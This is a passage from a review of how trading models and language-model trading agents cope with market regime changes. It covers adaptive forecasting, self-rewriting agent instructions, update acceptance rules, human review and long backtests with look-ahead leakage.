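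The gains depend on how accurate the forecasts are, because step 3 moves the policy towards whatever would make money if they were right. If a forecast is mostly noise, the policy moves in a mostly random direction. Go and colleagues tested this by shrinking or enlarging the real forecasts' errors to create artificial forecasts with a chosen R², the share of the variation in daily price changes that a forecast explains. At an R² of 0.05, adjustment raised the Sharpe ratio in every comparison. At 0.005 it sometimes lowered it, in one case from 0.86 to 0.54 for a share policy in 2024. Nobody could trade on these artificial forecasts, since making them requires knowing future prices. The real forecasts had an average R² of 0.016 for shares and 0.029 for currencies.

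R² is only a rough guide, though. The real share forecasts for 2024 also had an R² of about 0.005, yet they raised the Sharpe ratio of the same policy to 1.41. This may be because the real forecaster was better on some days and shares than on others, while the artificial forecasts had the same skill everywhere.

No single step size suited every market and year, either. The experiments used one size throughout. With steps three times as large, all five share policies did worse than their frozen copies in 2024, whereas on currencies a step ten times as large would have nearly doubled the average gain. The researchers suggest that future versions could adapt the step to the forecaster's estimated skill. Just after a break, that estimate would rest on very little data.

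FinPILOT's forecaster stayed fixed during each test year, so the policy kept adjusting to forecasts from a model trained on earlier data. The average gain in Sharpe ratio on the shares was 0.80 in 2023, 0.23 in 2024 and 0.10 in 2025, the year of the tariff shock. Annual figures can't show whether the shock caused the small gain in 2025, but they provide no evidence that daily adjustment helps most when the market changes abruptly.

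### Training on many regimes

Developers can also expose a model to many regimes before it trades. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, trained a market maker this way in a simulated exchange. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when both offers are accepted. It risks trading on only one side and building up a position that loses money if the price moves against it.

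Algorithm A learned in a market where each incoming order was equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. In the test, the probability of a purchase jumped to a new random value between 20% and 80% about every 60 orders, and the algorithm received no notice. When buyers dominated, they kept taking its offers to sell, so it built up a short position (it owed shares) while the buying pushed the price up. Its profits fell as it repeatedly hit its limit of eight units held or owed. On average, it lost 39% as much in the changing market as it had earned in the balanced one.

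Algorithm B learned from scratch in the changing market, where it earned 37. It also had two extra inputs: a running estimate of whether buyers or sellers dominated and for how long, and a measure of which of its own offers was closer to the front of the queue. Moret and Lillo changed the training, the inputs and several learning settings together, so it is unclear from the results which of these changes repaired the failure.

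B then coped with further hidden regime changes without any more learning or human recalibration. It stayed profitable when regimes lasted a quarter or four times as long as those in its training. Its average profit fell by about 16% in a harder test, in which regime lengths varied at random and the same side often dominated several regimes in a row.

The task in this experiment is easier than most trading in two ways. B was never tested on order imbalances outside the range used in training, where the probability of a purchase stayed between 20% and 80%. Changes in the direction of order flow can also be detected quickly. In CUSUM's units, a shift from 50% to 70% purchases supplies about 0.08 of evidence per order, ten times what the flip in Sharpe ratio from 1 to −1 supplied per day, and a busy share can attract thousands of orders a day.

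Real price histories also contain far fewer regimes than a simulator can generate. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) used three: 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 19%, and 2023 and 2024, when it gained 26% and 25%. The models predicted which of about 300 large US companies' shares would rise or fall most the next day. For each type of model, a search program tried 30 combinations of the settings that developers fix before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. It scored each combination on its trading results in all three years, with a heavy penalty for a loss in any of them. Le Grice then refitted the models on data from 2015 to 2024 and tested them on 2025.

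The best-performing model combined XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with TabNet, a neural network. It returned 51% in 2025 with a Sharpe ratio of 2.44, compared with 18% and 0.77 for the S&P 500.

It isn't clear that tuning across regimes produced the gains. Le Grice tuned every model this way, so there is no model tuned on a single year for comparison. The same procedure also led to very different returns in 2025, and results in the three tuning years were a poor guide to them. The FT-Transformer network made money in all three years but earned only 3% in 2025, while a simpler network that had lost money in 2023 earned 17%.

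The winning result was fragile too. Adding random noise equal to 5% of each input's usual variation cut the return from 51% to 25%, and noise of 20% cut it to 3%. The portfolio held only a dozen positions at a time, so a few different choices could change the year's result. Le Grice calculated a p-value of 0.011 for the part of the return that market movements didn't explain, but this was the best of six strategies. Multiplying the p-value by six, a cautious correction for that selection, gives 0.066, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

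This portfolio did come through the tariff shock well, partly because of its design. It held equal amounts in shares predicted to rise and in short positions on shares predicted to fall, so a general fall in prices had little effect on it. That protection didn't depend on the models detecting the shock.

### Keeping old skills

Training on new conditions can destroy what a model learned from old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it learns in one shared set of parameters. Ordinary training adjusts these parameters to reduce error on the new data, without measuring the effect on performance elsewhere. For example, a network could learn from the 1990s that stocks and bonds sometimes fall together, then lose that knowledge through years of retraining on data from 2003 to 2019.

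Moret and Lillo guarded against forgetting when they developed Algorithm B into Algorithm C. They gave it extra training on a pool of 256 simulated markets, chose the ones where it did badly more often, and regularly replaced the easiest ones. To the usual training error they added a penalty of

0.001 × ‖θ − θ_B‖²

where θ stands for the new parameters and θ_B for Algorithm B's. The further the parameters move from their old values, the more the training error has to improve to justify the move. In two stress tests C earned about 14% and 17% more than B on average, and its profits varied less. The researchers also found that choosing hard markets gave 7% to 9% more profit than choosing them at random, although they ran that comparison only once. They didn't compare training with and without the penalty, so nobody knows how much forgetting it prevented.

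FinPILOT has no such penalty. It adjusts its policy twice a day, so the policy can drift from its starting point over about 500 adjustments a year. But Go and colleagues began each test year with a newly trained policy, which limits how much of its training the policy could lose.

Preserving old skills is a disadvantage when the old regime never returns, because the penalty keeps the model close to patterns that no longer apply. Choosing how much old data to keep involves the same trade-off.

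A system can keep several models and switch between them instead of overwriting them. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes a system with a pool of specialist trading policies. It stores numerical descriptions of many past market periods, with a record of how each specialist performed afterwards. Before trading, it looks up the periods most similar to the present, and a language model uses their records to pick the specialist that will decide the portfolio. In the stock market test, switching produced a cumulative return of 34%, compared with 26% for the best single specialist, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.74.

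Asadi and Safabakhsh also prove that adding a specialist that is better in some conditions can't make the switching mechanism worse. If this holds in practice, a fund could add a model for a new regime without disturbing the existing ones. But the system has to estimate from past episodes which specialist is best, and each new specialist is another candidate that may have performed well by luck.

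Switching between specialists suits market regimes that recur. A system with records from the 1990s could have looked up how its specialists performed when stocks and bonds last fell together. When a market has no precedent, even the most similar past period may be a poor match. Asadi and Safabakhsh raise this objection against earlier systems that learned which specialist to use, but it also applies to systems that look up past periods.

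### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A fund that periodically refits its model still has to decide when to do it. Dasari's *When to Retrain* limited the number of retrainings and included a delay before each took effect. In its tests on artificial data, a model made 10,000 predictions and could retrain about 5, 10 or 20 times. Each replacement took over 11 to 520 steps after the decision to retrain, and conditions began to change halfway through the 10,000 predictions. The table gives the average accuracy after the change began for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

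| When the model retrained | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signalled drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold outperformed the schedule under recurring drift, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its results also depended heavily on chance. In an early trial with identical settings and a budget of five retrainings, it used the whole budget before the drift on two of the three random data streams and after the drift on the third.

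Under abrupt drift, the threshold method was more accurate with long retraining delays (71.7%) than with short ones (49.3%). With short delays, false alarms used up the retraining budget before the drift began. With long delays, the model couldn't start a new retraining until the last one had finished, so part of the budget remained when the drift came. Dasari doesn't recommend slow retraining on these grounds, since the delay only hid the effects of a trigger prone to false alarms. A slow human approval process might improve such a system for the same reason, even if the people involved had no insight into the market.

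Delays could also disrupt the retraining schedule. With 20 planned retrainings, one was due every 500 steps, but the longest of these delays was 520 steps. At that delay, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one hadn't finished.

The only financial data set of the three in the main experiment consists of loans from the online lender LendingClub. On these loans, scheduled retraining reached 70.4% accuracy after the drift, against 69.2% for ADWIN, 66.7% for the error threshold and 48.9% for a model that never retrained. The ranking is based on only three pairs of years, and the gap between the schedule and ADWIN is small. On the card-fraud data, which Dasari left out of the main experiment, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations, because fraud is so rare that the error rate fluctuates erratically.

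Neither data set involves trading, where a model's errors cost money in proportion to the size of its positions. Real lenders may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. Dasari expects such delays to hurt triggered retraining especially, because a trigger can't respond to errors that nobody has seen yet.

The loan results also show that retraining can discard useful knowledge. With online learning, the model reached 71.5% accuracy without full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining. Dasari attributes the difference to training replacement models from scratch on a small batch of recent data. The simulator deployed each replacement automatically, without checking that it was better than the model it replaced. Such a check might have rejected some of them.

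### Choices that stayed with the researchers

In all six studies, people made choices that determined how far the system could adapt. Go and colleagues fixed the size of FinPILOT's steps. Moret and Lillo decided how unbalanced the simulated order flow could become, and Le Grice decided how heavily to penalise a losing year. Dasari set the alarm thresholds separately for each data set, using examples of abrupt drift, which may have favoured the triggers when drift was abrupt. The researchers also knew that their tests would contain a change, whereas a fund has to make the same choices without knowing when the next change will come or what kind it will be.

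None of the six studies had a person recalibrate the model during the test. The researchers compared their systems with frozen copies, other algorithms or a portfolio that held the market. FinPILOT's results, for instance, can't show whether a fund's staff would have handled April 2025 better or worse than the automatic adjustments did.

Such a person would be hard to add to a backtest, because anyone recruited now could already know how the tariff shock ended. A simulator avoids this problem by generating new order flow for each run. With Moret and Lillo's simulator, researchers could let people retrain Algorithm A with a different penalty for holding inventory whenever they thought the market had changed, then compare their profits with those of an automatic version. When Moret and Lillo made that penalty five times as strong, A's profits still fell as regimes grew longer, but by less.

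## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own instructions

A trading agent built on a language model follows written instructions on what information to gather, what to calculate and how to size its positions. Changing these instructions changes how the agent trades without changing the model's parameters. Developers usually write the instructions once, before trading starts, but several research groups have let the model revise them based on its own results. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a self-modifying system can handle a regime change without human help.

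### Rewriting every five days

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, tested an agent that divides its money between cash and the shares of 15 large US companies. It can look up prices, search the news and run Python code. The experiment repeats four steps:

1. For five trading days, the agent follows the same instructions. Each day it gathers information, sets the weight of each share in the portfolio and writes down a reason for each choice.
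2. The program stores these choices and reasons alongside what each share and the whole portfolio then earned.
3. A second call to the same language model receives this record and the current instructions. Its task is to work out which instructions helped or hurt, and to rewrite the full text accordingly.
4. The agent trades on the new text for the next five days.

No person or program checks the new text before the agent uses it. In a month of about 20 trading days, only three rewrites come early enough to affect any trades.

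The table compares this agent's returns with those of two agents whose instructions were fixed and those from buying and holding equal amounts of the 15 shares. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for the first three months and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for the rest, and averaged three runs of each agent.

| Month | Rewriting agent | Fixed agent, same tools | Fixed agent, no tools | Buying and holding |
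|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5.10% | 3.30% | 1.89% | 4.11% |
| April 2025 | −6.60% | −4.71% | −5.06% | −2.48% |
| September 2025 | 6.84% | 4.86% | 4.15% | 5.79% |
| November 2025 | −1.07% | −2.24% | −1.73% | 0.09% |
| February 2026 | 2.92% | 2.29% | −1.83% | 0.23% |
| April 2026 | 3.69% | 4.73% | 11.64% | 9.23% |

The rewriting agent beat the fixed agent that had the same tools in four of the six months and did worse in both Aprils. It averaged 1.8% a month over the six months, compared with 1.4% for the fixed agent and 2.8% for buying and holding.

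Much of January's gain came from a single day. On 24 January the rewriting agent had 2.9% of its portfolio in the chip maker Nvidia, compared with 10.7% for the fixed agent. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on the next trading day, when the rewriting agent lost 0.03% and the fixed agent lost 1.11%. That gap accounts for about 60% of the difference between them for the month. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller position to rewritten instructions that put longer-term measures of risk ahead of recent gains and good news. The rewrite may well have helped, but one lucky day is weak evidence that it would help again.

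April 2025 is the closest of these months to a regime break, because the tariff announcements caused a crash and then a sharp recovery. The rewriting agent kept an average of 27.1% of its money in cash, against 17.1% for the fixed agent, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it therefore missed part of the recovery. The first rewrite would have come around 7 April, after several days of heavy losses, and US share prices reached their low on 8 April. If those losses led the model to be more careful, it became so just as prices were about to recover. April 2026 is harder to explain. A fund tracking the S&P 500 rose 9.7% that month and never fell more than 0.9% from its peak, yet the rewriting agent held 40.1% in cash, against 4.3% for the fixed agent without tools.

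Rewriting more often than every five days lowered returns. Over the three months with GPT-5-mini, the average monthly return was 0.16% with daily rewrites, 0.97% with a rewrite every three days, 1.78% with one every five days and 1.54% with one every seven. The fixed agent averaged 1.15%, more than the daily and three-day versions, though the three-day version had a higher Sharpe ratio than the fixed agent. A rewrite based on a single day's result mostly responds to noise. The main results may slightly overstate performance, because half of them come from the same months in which five days was the best of the four intervals.

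Access to tools also mattered. Kim and colleagues ran the same rewriting loop on an agent that received prices and news but couldn't look anything up or run code, and its returns fell in five of the six months. With tools, the rewritten instructions led the agent to run code between 2.6 and 4.5 times a day instead of about once. The fixed agent calculated the same five statistics on nearly every day of the three 2025 months, whatever the market was doing. In April the rewriting agent added measures of extreme losses, but they didn't prevent a larger loss. In September it added trend indicators.

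In a longer test of 50 trading days from September to November 2025, the agent that rewrote its instructions earned 10.56%, compared with 8.88% for the agent with fixed instructions. It still led in the four better months after a trading cost of 0.1%, partly because it traded less.

*ATLAS* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its program also uses market feedback to rewrite an agent's instructions, and it beat existing methods most clearly in highly volatile markets. Kim and colleagues tested an agent modelled on that design, which revised its trading strategy but not how it used its tools. That agent lost 6.85% in April 2025 and did worse than the fixed agent with tools in both Aprils. The disagreement is unresolved because Kim and colleagues adapted the design and did not repeat the original experiment.

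### When a learned relation reverses

A month's return depends on both skill and luck, and it can't show whether an agent has dropped a rule that stopped working. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark designed to test this. Its markets are simulated, with properties copied from real cryptocurrency trading, so the researchers know exactly when a relation changes. It has 1,800 task streams of five trading lessons each. After each lesson, the agent can update its stored memories or its written trading instructions, while the language model itself stays the same.

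A third of these are "reversal" streams, in which the relation behind the first three lessons reverses for the last two. The other streams test whether lessons carry over to new tasks and whether later lessons cause forgetting. After each lesson, the researchers copy the agent's stored text and test the copy on a hidden task, without telling the agent the result. The score is the percentage return, minus penalties for breaking trading limits and for excessive drawdown.

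Let Y₃, Y₄ and Y₅ be the agent's scores on a hidden task that follows the new relation, after three, four and five lessons. B₃, B₄ and B₅ are the scores of a baseline agent that stores nothing. The revision gain after one lesson in the new relation is

(Y₄ − Y₃) − (B₄ − B₃)

and after two lessons it is

(Y₅ − Y₃) − (B₅ − B₃)

Lin and colleagues average each over many streams. Subtracting the baseline's change removes ups and downs that have nothing to do with learning.

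None of the nine methods compared with the baseline had a statistically significant revision gain after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

The averages also show that a revision gain can be misleading on its own. The largest gain over the two lessons, 0.72 points, came from a method that stores a new rule after a single piece of evidence. It started 0.63 points below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it, so most of the gain was recovery from a bad start. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to one document of instructions, fell to 0.56 points below the baseline after the first new lesson and rose to 0.44 above it after the second. SkillBoost, which writes several alternative documents and tests them, was 0.38 points above the baseline after the first lesson and level with it after the second.

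Two lessons provide very little evidence, since each contains 24 market steps and three trading decisions. An agent that fails to adapt in that time might still adapt with more data, and the theory of detection suggests that anyone would struggle with so little. But the methods were also unstable, and more data may not fix that. In a small additional test, SkillOpt finished 5.6 points above the baseline after five lessons in one order and 3.9 points below it after the same lessons in reverse order.

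### Choosing which update to keep

An agent that revises its own instructions has to propose a change and then decide whether to keep it. Lin and colleagues examined these steps separately. When a program proposed four candidate updates at a time instead of one, the best candidate improved by 0.50 points, but the program often failed to pick the better candidates. The gap between the best candidate and the version it saved widened by 0.16 points, and results in markets that differed from the lessons fell by 1.46 points.

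The researchers then compared two ways of accepting updates. The open rule saves changes without requiring an improvement. The safeguarded rule requires a higher average score on a set of practice tasks and limits how many of those tasks can get worse. They tested all the candidates on hidden tasks afterwards to see which decisions had been right.

| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
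| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved hidden-task results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between practice and hidden-task results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates and raised the average score in unfamiliar markets by 1.42 points, mainly because the program accepted fewer updates. Practice results agreed with hidden-task results only about 56% of the time under either rule, so the safeguarded program was no better at telling good updates from bad ones.

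A rough calculation suggests that real markets make this even harder. Suppose a rewrite truly raises a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio by 0.5, and the old and new versions have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.9 between their daily returns. If both run side by side for T years, the measured difference in Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about

√(0.2/T)

which is 1.55 for one month. The better version then comes out ahead only 63% of the time, and it would take more than two years of data to raise this to 95%. Generating more rewrites doesn't help. If a program tests ten worthless rewrites for a month and their luck is independent, the best of them will on average seem to raise the Sharpe ratio by 2.4. A language model can write ten sets of instructions in minutes, so the supply of ideas is rarely what holds such a system back.

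Most practice tasks just after a regime change come from the old regime, as with the momentum fund's held-back data. In one case that Lin and colleagues describe from a reversal stream, SkillBoost wrote several candidate instructions and checked them on three tasks from before the reversal and one from after it. The table gives the change in score for three candidates (a fourth left the score unchanged).

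| Candidate | Old tasks, average | New task | All four tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| C | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost accepts an update only if fewer than a quarter of the tasks get worse. Each of these candidates made one task in four worse, so SkillBoost rejected them all. A rule that took the highest average would have selected C, which suits the relation that had just ended, while one based only on the two most recent tasks would have selected B.

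The right choice depends on how likely the new relation is to last. If p is the probability that the next task follows it, the expected gain from B is 12.1p − 2.9(1 − p), and from C it is 5.3(1 − p) − 8.9p. B is better when p is above 28%, and C is better when it is below. At least one of the two has a positive expected gain at every value of p, so on these figures rejecting everything was never the best decision. The figures are uncertain, since B's 12.1 comes from a single task. Any acceptance rule builds in an assumption about p through the tasks it checks, even if its designers never thought about it. Choosing those tasks is much like choosing how much old data to keep when refitting a model.

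### Narrowing what can change

One response is to give the language model less freedom. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form instructions with a short list of if-then rules that a person can read. One rule cuts optimistic forecasts by 30% when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility in US shares, is above 25. The language model looks at the 20 worst days in four months of training data, works out which rules were responsible, and changes, adds or removes individual rules. The system accepts the new list if, in a one-month check, it earns at least about as much as the best earlier one. After five rounds, the list stays fixed for two months of test trading.

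The tests covered 122 trading days in 2025 and 2026. With GPT-4o-mini, editing the rules raised the average return across three groups of shares from 0.6% to 20.9%. The edited rules earned 33.2% on AI and technology shares, compared with 7.3% for the original rules. The researchers then let the model rewrite the same rules as free text, keeping everything else the same, including the one-month check, and this version lost 12.1%. The check had let damaging rewrites through, which isn't surprising because a month of returns is so little evidence.

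That result seems to conflict with the four good months in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where free-form rewriting helped without any check. The two studies used different models and portfolios, and the 12.1% loss comes from one model on one group of shares. Neither study is enough to show whether free-form rewriting is harmful in general.

Structured rules can still fit one regime too closely. On the technology shares, the model reversed a rule that had discounted recent price rises, and the agent began following them. This suited the AI rally of 2025 but would have lost a lot of money if the rally had collapsed. With GPT-4.1-mini, the technology portfolio fell as much as 27.3% from its peak, mostly in the second half of the test. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the market moving away from the training data, although the program had learned a new list of rules before each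 two-month test.

*MOIRA* (Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies different limits to an agent that trades pairs, buying one share and selling short another whose price usually moves with it. The agent profits if the gap between the two prices changes in the expected direction. It learns general trading principles during 28 days of training, and keeps a new one only if it raises the return when the program replays those days. The principles stay fixed during the test, but the agent keeps notes on its last three days, including what the opposite trade would have earned. It can also choose a new pair, but only every 23 trading days and only if a fixed scoring formula or the news indicates that the old relationship has broken down.

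This agent traded for 304 sessions, from January 2025 to March 2026, without retraining. It earned 25.4% with GPT-5.4-mini (Sharpe ratio 0.83) and 16.2% with GPT-4.1-mini (Sharpe ratio 0.61), while the best comparison strategy earned 2.6%. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over a period this long is about 0.9, so neither ratio is clearly different from zero. In a separate 75-session test within the same period, the GPT-4.1-mini version earned 30.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.62, which suggests how much a short test can overstate an agent's performance.

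The 75-session test ran from February to May 2025, a period that included the tariff shock. When the researchers stopped the agent from replacing its pair, its return fell from 30.6% to 2.8% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 24.3% to 15.4% with GPT-5.4-mini. This is fairly good evidence that a system can usefully abandon a failed relationship on its own, although it followed a formula and a timetable that people had written. Giannouris and colleagues kept the daily notes, the part of the system that most resembles self-rewriting, in all of these comparisons, so it is unclear whether the notes contributed anything. Across the models they tried, more frequent updates and pair changes did not consistently raise returns.

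A system can also adapt without accepting any new text. Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, used three cryptocurrency agents with fixed roles. One studies prices, one studies activity on the blockchains and one studies the economy and market mood. Every day the system forms seven portfolios, one from each agent, one from each pair and one from all three together. It then gives each agent credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the gains from teamwork. For agent 1 this is

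φ₁ = ⅓v(1) + ⅙[v(1,2) − v(2)] + ⅙[v(1,3) − v(3)] + ⅓[v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)]

where v is the past performance of each combination, with recent results counting more. Each term measures how much better a group does once agent 1 joins it. Agents with more credit get more influence over the final portfolio. The system starts with equal weights and moves towards the calculated ones as evidence builds up.

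Over 1,037 days from March 2023 to December 2025, the system returned 440%, against 280% for holding equal amounts of the 13 cryptocurrencies. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.51 before costs and 1.23 after a trading cost of 0.1%, only slightly above the equal-weight portfolio's 1.13 at the same cost. The credit calculation explains a small part of the performance. With the same agents and risk controls, it raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.137 compared with weighting the agents equally. It did so in all five runs, but every run covered the same market history.

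The calculated weights also change slowly, because a result from 252 days ago still counts 37% as much as today's. The system reacts faster through separate multipliers, which use the past 30 days of returns to favour particular agents in rising, falling or volatile markets. Pei and colleagues set the multipliers for each type of market beforehand, so the system responds quickly only to the types they anticipated.

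### Whether a person would choose better

If choosing updates is the weak point, human review is an obvious remedy, and some designs assume it. Chen and colleagues write that each quarterly revision of their rules would need human review before use. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) proposes trading software that marks every adapted strategy as unvalidated until it has test results of its own. Even with good results, a strategy can trade real money only within limits that the user has granted. Neither paper, nor any other experiment described here, measures whether people accept better updates than an automatic check does.

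Human reviewers may not judge updates any better than a program does. A reviewer who compares a month of returns for two versions of an agent faces the same 63% odds as a program. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of the updates that the open rule accepted improved the results. A reviewer would therefore have to reject most updates, and plausible explanations from a language model could make that harder.

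A person could probably help most by estimating p, the chance that a change will last. Someone who judged that a central bank had changed its policy for good could accept candidate B after a single new task, but would be wrong if the change turned out to be temporary. As with noticing a change, a person has a clear advantage over a language model only when they have information that the system lacks.

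If the agent stores its instructions as a list, a reviewer can manage to check one changed rule, but predicting the effect of a full rewrite every five days is much harder. Even with a readable list, the reviewer relies on the language model's own report of which rules it applied to each trade, and the model could misapply a sensible rule that the reviewer approved.

This would not be difficult to test. EvoPathBench already produces candidate updates with practice scores, and its hidden tasks later show which updates were good. Researchers could give experienced traders the same candidates and scores, then compare their rates of harmful and missed updates with those in the table. Data from live platforms could also help. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) studies 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days using settings and strategy text from their users.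 Comparing results before and after users edited that text would be informative, though people tend to edit after losses, when results may improve anyway.

### Newer models

None of the main experiments used the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a stronger model might judge updates better. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Chen and colleagues used even older models. Two other groups used the most recent models. Giannouris and colleagues went up to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Lin and colleagues used the large Chinese models Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.

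The evidence on whether stronger models adapt better is mixed. In the pair-trading experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than the 4-billion version in every comparison. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which is built for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than GPT-4.1-mini, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lin and colleagues found that even their large models did not reliably revise outdated rules.

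A model trained on text from 2025 may have learned which shares rose that year, so backtests of trading agents tend to use old models. Kim's and Chen's groups both chose models whose training data ended before their tests began. GPT-5.4-mini came out in 2026, and its training data may cover some of the months in which it earned its 25.4%. EvoPathBench avoids most of this problem because it generates its own price paths, so researchers could run the reversal test on a new model as soon as it is released.

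## Long backtests and live tests of language-model traders

Most experiments with trading agents last between a month and a year, which is seldom long enough to include more than one regime change. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on two decades of US share prices. FinMem keeps a layered memory of past market events, and FinAgent adds tools and chart reading. Both ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

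### Two decades of backtests

The FINSABER test framework covers 2004 to 2024. It draws companies from the S&P 500 as the index stood at the time, including those that later failed, because a list of today's winners would make almost any strategy look good. Each test lasted one year, and a strategy could prepare on data from the previous two years. The agent decided each day whether to buy, hold or sell one company's shares, and nobody adjusted it during the year. The researchers averaged the results across many companies.

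They called a calendar year "bull" if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, "bear" if it fell by at least 20%, and "sideways" otherwise. The table gives the average Sharpe ratios for bull and bear years.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when markets fell. ARIMA, a statistical method from the 1970s that forecasts prices from past prices, had a positive Sharpe ratio in all three regimes.

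The finding about rising markets is better supported than the one about falling markets, because the sample contains several bull years but only one bear year, 2008. In 2022 a fund tracking the index lost 18.6%, just short of the threshold for a bear year, and 2020 counts as sideways because share prices had more than recovered from the March crash by December. In 2008, only FinMem clearly did worse than buying and holding, since FinAgent's result was very close to it.

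The long test shows that the agents' earlier successes were fragile. FinMem's developers had reported a 23.3% gain on Microsoft shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated the test over the same dates, FinMem lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with the larger GPT-4o, while holding the shares earned 21.2%.

### Look-ahead leakage

A backtest has look-ahead leakage when it uses information that nobody had at the time. With a language model, this can happen even if the researchers handle the market data correctly, because the model's training text covers the test period. GPT-4o, for example, was trained on text written long after 2008, including many accounts of which banks failed and when prices recovered.

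Memorization is a particular problem for tests of regime changes. A model that has memorized that US shares hit their low on 23 March 2020 could buy then without detecting any change in the market, and the purchase would look like adaptation.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much the models recall of past share price moves. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, and a small Llama model scored 0.06.

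Backtests can also leak future news. Many match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at that day's 16:00 close. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines by date and traded at the close. It lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used the true publication times and traded at the next opening price. The error probably grows in a crisis, when important announcements often come overnight and prices jump further in response.

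Li and colleagues argue that leakage can't explain their result, since it should have helped the agents and they did badly anyway. That is a fair defence of a negative finding, but leakage could still explain a backtest in which an agent does well through 2008. It is also unclear how much the models use their memory. When Wang showed GPT-5.6 Luna the real names of the shares, its forecasts for 2022 did not improve, although it could recall the price moves when asked directly.

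### Later models in a crash, a bear market and a rally

Wang also tested six later models in 91 backtests. The models ranged from a small free one to mid-size commercial ones, and did not include the developers' largest. The backtests cover 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to 11 November. After every fifth trading day, the agent received prices, indicators, recent headlines and a label for the current market regime. It could hold up to ten of 56 large US shares and keep the rest in cash, which earned interest. The table gives average returns from runs with names and dates disguised to make the period harder to recognise.

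| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 bear market | 2026 rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |

These models were also too cautious in a rising market, since none matched the index fund in 2026. But they weren't too aggressive in 2022, when all six did much better than the fund because they held little stock, on average 44% of the portfolio, and not because they picked good shares. Wang separated the part of each return that came from exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, is the usual measure of skill. It averaged −2.3% a year and was not significantly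 different from zero in any of the 91 runs.

The crash of 2020 shows most clearly how the agents handled a sudden break. When the market peaked on 19 February, they had 69% of their money in shares. They had cut this to 14% by 23 March, when prices were lowest, and had raised it to only 42% by the end of June, when most of the rebound was over. Selling limited their losses. In one set of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents lost 16.6% between peak and low, about half the index fund's 33.7%. But nothing prompted them to buy back in time. A fund also has to decide when to buy back after a drawdown stop has halted its trading, and the rewriting agent that Kim and colleagues tested probably also failed to buy back in time in April 2025.

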